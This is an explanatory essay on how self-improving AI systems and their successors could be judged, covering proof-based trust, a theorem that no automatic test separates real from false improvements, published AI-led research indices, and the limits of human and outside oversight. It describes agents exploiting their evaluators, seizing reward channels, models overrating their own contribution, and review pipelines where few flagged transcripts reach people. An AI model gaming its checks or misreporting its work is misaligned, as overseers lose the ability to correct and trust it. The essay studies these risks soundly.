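One solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be a basic system T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor by this method. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even though successors are supposed to be more capable.

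Agents could also trust their successors without such a proof, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Today's agent doesn't press it, because it trusts tomorrow's agent to either press it or leave it to a reliable successor. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. A deadline would help here, since the last agent before it can't leave the job to anyone else, but not every goal has a deadline.

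A third possibility is for the successor to submit a proof with each action it proposes. The parent can check the proof line by line, so it doesn't need to believe that everything T proves is true. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the successor could still be far better than the parent at finding good actions. However, the parent must remain in charge and check every action, which limits how much it can delegate.

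Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in formal logic and some extensions to probabilistic reasoning, where many of the same obstacles reappear. A workshop summary, *Vingean Reflection*, says the existing solutions deal with the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are "by no means satisfactory". *Embedded Agency* says the results apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable result rather than the best one.

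All these approaches assume that the parent and the successor have the same fixed goal, G. The parent checks whether the successor's actions will achieve G. If nobody has specified G, or if the successor may replace it, the parent has no statement to prove.

### No automatic test is perfect

Working self-improving systems have mostly replaced proofs with statistical estimates and external benchmarks, according to a review by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can reliably tell real improvements from false ones for all possible programs.

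A gate is a program that examines the current agent p and a candidate q and always outputs "accept" or "reject". It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

To show that no gate has both properties, Moser and colleagues use a very simple standard, by which a program is good if it outputs 1 on a certain input and bad otherwise. They start with a bad program p and construct a candidate q that works as follows:

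1. It runs the gate on p and on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, q is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a false improvement. If the gate rejects q, q is a real improvement that the gate has missed. Making the gate random doesn't solve the problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Asking the gate only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, instead of judging each one, doesn't help either.

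The candidate in this proof, q, contains only a few instructions besides the gate's own code, and the same construction defeats any gate, however sophisticated. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the successor being more capable than its judge. It also doesn't show how often a gate will make mistakes on the candidates it is likely to meet, since there is rarely a reason for a program to behave well only if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues compare q to systems that exploit their evaluators, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

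A gate can avoid these problems if it tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time. It can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current agent. But this guarantees a higher score only during the test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each update raises the tested score and lowers the true score.

For example, suppose a company tests each new version of a trading program for a month. Every version makes slightly more money in its first month than the previous one did, but also takes on larger debts that fall due a year later. Each update passes the test even though it leaves the company worse off.

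### How much of the research does AI lead?

AI developers already have to judge successors that their own models helped to build, and some now publish figures on how much the models contribute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That was the August figure, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

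Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It used its own models to make the ratings, and they may overrate their own contribution or misjudge how much a person contributed outside the written record. The distinction between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because around 64 per cent of the work was rated AL3. If the models wrongly rated one in ten of the tasks that belonged at AL3 as AL4, this would account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points.

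A constant error of that size couldn't explain most of the increase since February, when the index was below 1 per cent. A change in how the models apply the scale could explain more of it. A small change in the work could also have a large effect on the index if many tasks were already close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

Even a completely accurate index would measure only who did the work. A company could let AI lead half of its research and end up with a worse model than if people had led all of it. The index is more useful as a sign of how much the company depends on its current model's judgement. When Claude leads a task, a supervisor may see the result without having chosen the steps, so a mistake or a hidden fault is easier to miss.

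OpenAI also said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is closer to a measure of capability, because it concerns what the system can finish. But OpenAI's October estimates showed that the intern still often fails at shorter work. Because the tasks are well defined, somebody has already decided what would count as a good result, much as the rules of chess define a win.

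### Judges who already know the answer

Research often starts with a question for which nobody has defined a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle such questions. They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. They gave the agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work.

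The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and an author who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the study shows that an agent can be good at carrying out research but poor at deciding what research to do. An index of who led the work could easily miss this difference.

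The original authors were well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same question and knew which approaches had failed and what a convincing answer would have to explain. Conference reviewers usually know much less about the question, and Kirgis and colleagues consider blind peer review of AI-written papers too erratic to be a good test.

This advantage would disappear for a system that answered questions no person had been able to answer. Reviewers might still recognise a good answer, as people often understand a proof they couldn't have found. But an expert who rejected such work might be right, or might have failed to understand it. The study can therefore show that an agent is still behind human researchers, but it becomes less informative once agents are ahead.

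### More capable, and better for whom?

None of these measures shows whether a successor would be good for the people it affects. A more capable system is better at achieving whatever goal it has. Whether this is good for anyone else depends on the goal. A better trading program makes its owner richer but may make the people who trade against it poorer.

An agent can score highly on a measure of capability and still be far from what its designers wanted, even when they set out to reward something useful. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence scores agents by the reward they receive across many environments. Soares and Fallenstein expect the top scorers to include agents that find clever ways to seize control of their reward channel. Such an agent would be more capable according to the formula, but disastrous for anyone who wanted it to do the task the reward was meant to encourage.

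A parent that leaves work to its own later self can start from the goal it already has. *Embedded Agency* points out that building a different agent adds the problem of value loading, or how to give the agent the right goal. Solving the Löbian obstacle wouldn't solve this, because a parent could prove that its successor will achieve a goal G, and the successor could still harm people if G poorly described what they wanted.

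The published figures provide much less information about this than about capability. Raj reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety work. This measures effort rather than whether the next model will be safe, and Anthropic warns that it measures effort imperfectly, because some safety research takes a lot of people's time and little computing.

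### When people no longer understand the products

Hughes and colleagues want human observers to remain the reference. Their definition of open-endedness may help people recognise when they have lost track of a search, but not decide whether to continue it. If people always stop at that point, they give up every useful design they cannot understand.

People who can't judge how a design works can sometimes still judge whether its effects are good for them. A patient can tell whether a drug has relieved her pain without knowing any chemistry. Their judgment is less reliable if the harm appears late, as with a drug that damages the liver after 20 years. It fails if the product influences the verdict, as a program might if it were very good at persuading its users that it had helped them.

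People may also have too much to examine. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts of their work a week for further review, and software chose about 50 of those to pass on to people. People can make the final decision in the cases they see, but their judgement has no direct influence on the rest.

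People might not need to understand a design if they can check its results. Mathematics is the best case for this. Moser and colleagues published versions of their main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A reader who can't follow a proof can use such a check to confirm that it is valid, even if a far more intelligent system wrote it, but she must still understand what the theorem states to know what has been proved.

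Results are harder to check when the problem statement leaves something out. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit produced a signal, but presumably would have stopped working in a room without computers. People could discover the trick because they understood radios. If nobody understands how a design works, people may not think to test it under the right conditions.

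Checks are also easier to specify for narrow jobs. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that present methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an artificial general in charge of a war would be a different problem. The general would have much more freedom and would invent strategies nobody had foreseen. Without a formal definition of "good", a proof checker couldn't decide whether those strategies were good for the soldiers and civilians involved.

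A third view is that outsiders should do the judging. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. Outsiders have less reason to want a favourable result. They could, for example, sample the tasks that Claude supposedly led and ask the people involved what they contributed. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce its index with third-party validation.

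Making evaluators independent deals with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't make them more intelligent. A design that baffles its builders will probably baffle outsiders too. Outside evaluators could use an anchor, but it would contain only cases that people had been able to judge. They could also use AI models, but would then need a reason to trust those models. An older model that people have studied for years might be easier to trust, but it would be less capable than the system it had to judge.

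Outside evaluators can still check many things without understanding the successor, such as whether the agents could edit the program that scored them, whether anyone changed the test after seeing the results, and whether the company reported the runs that went badly.
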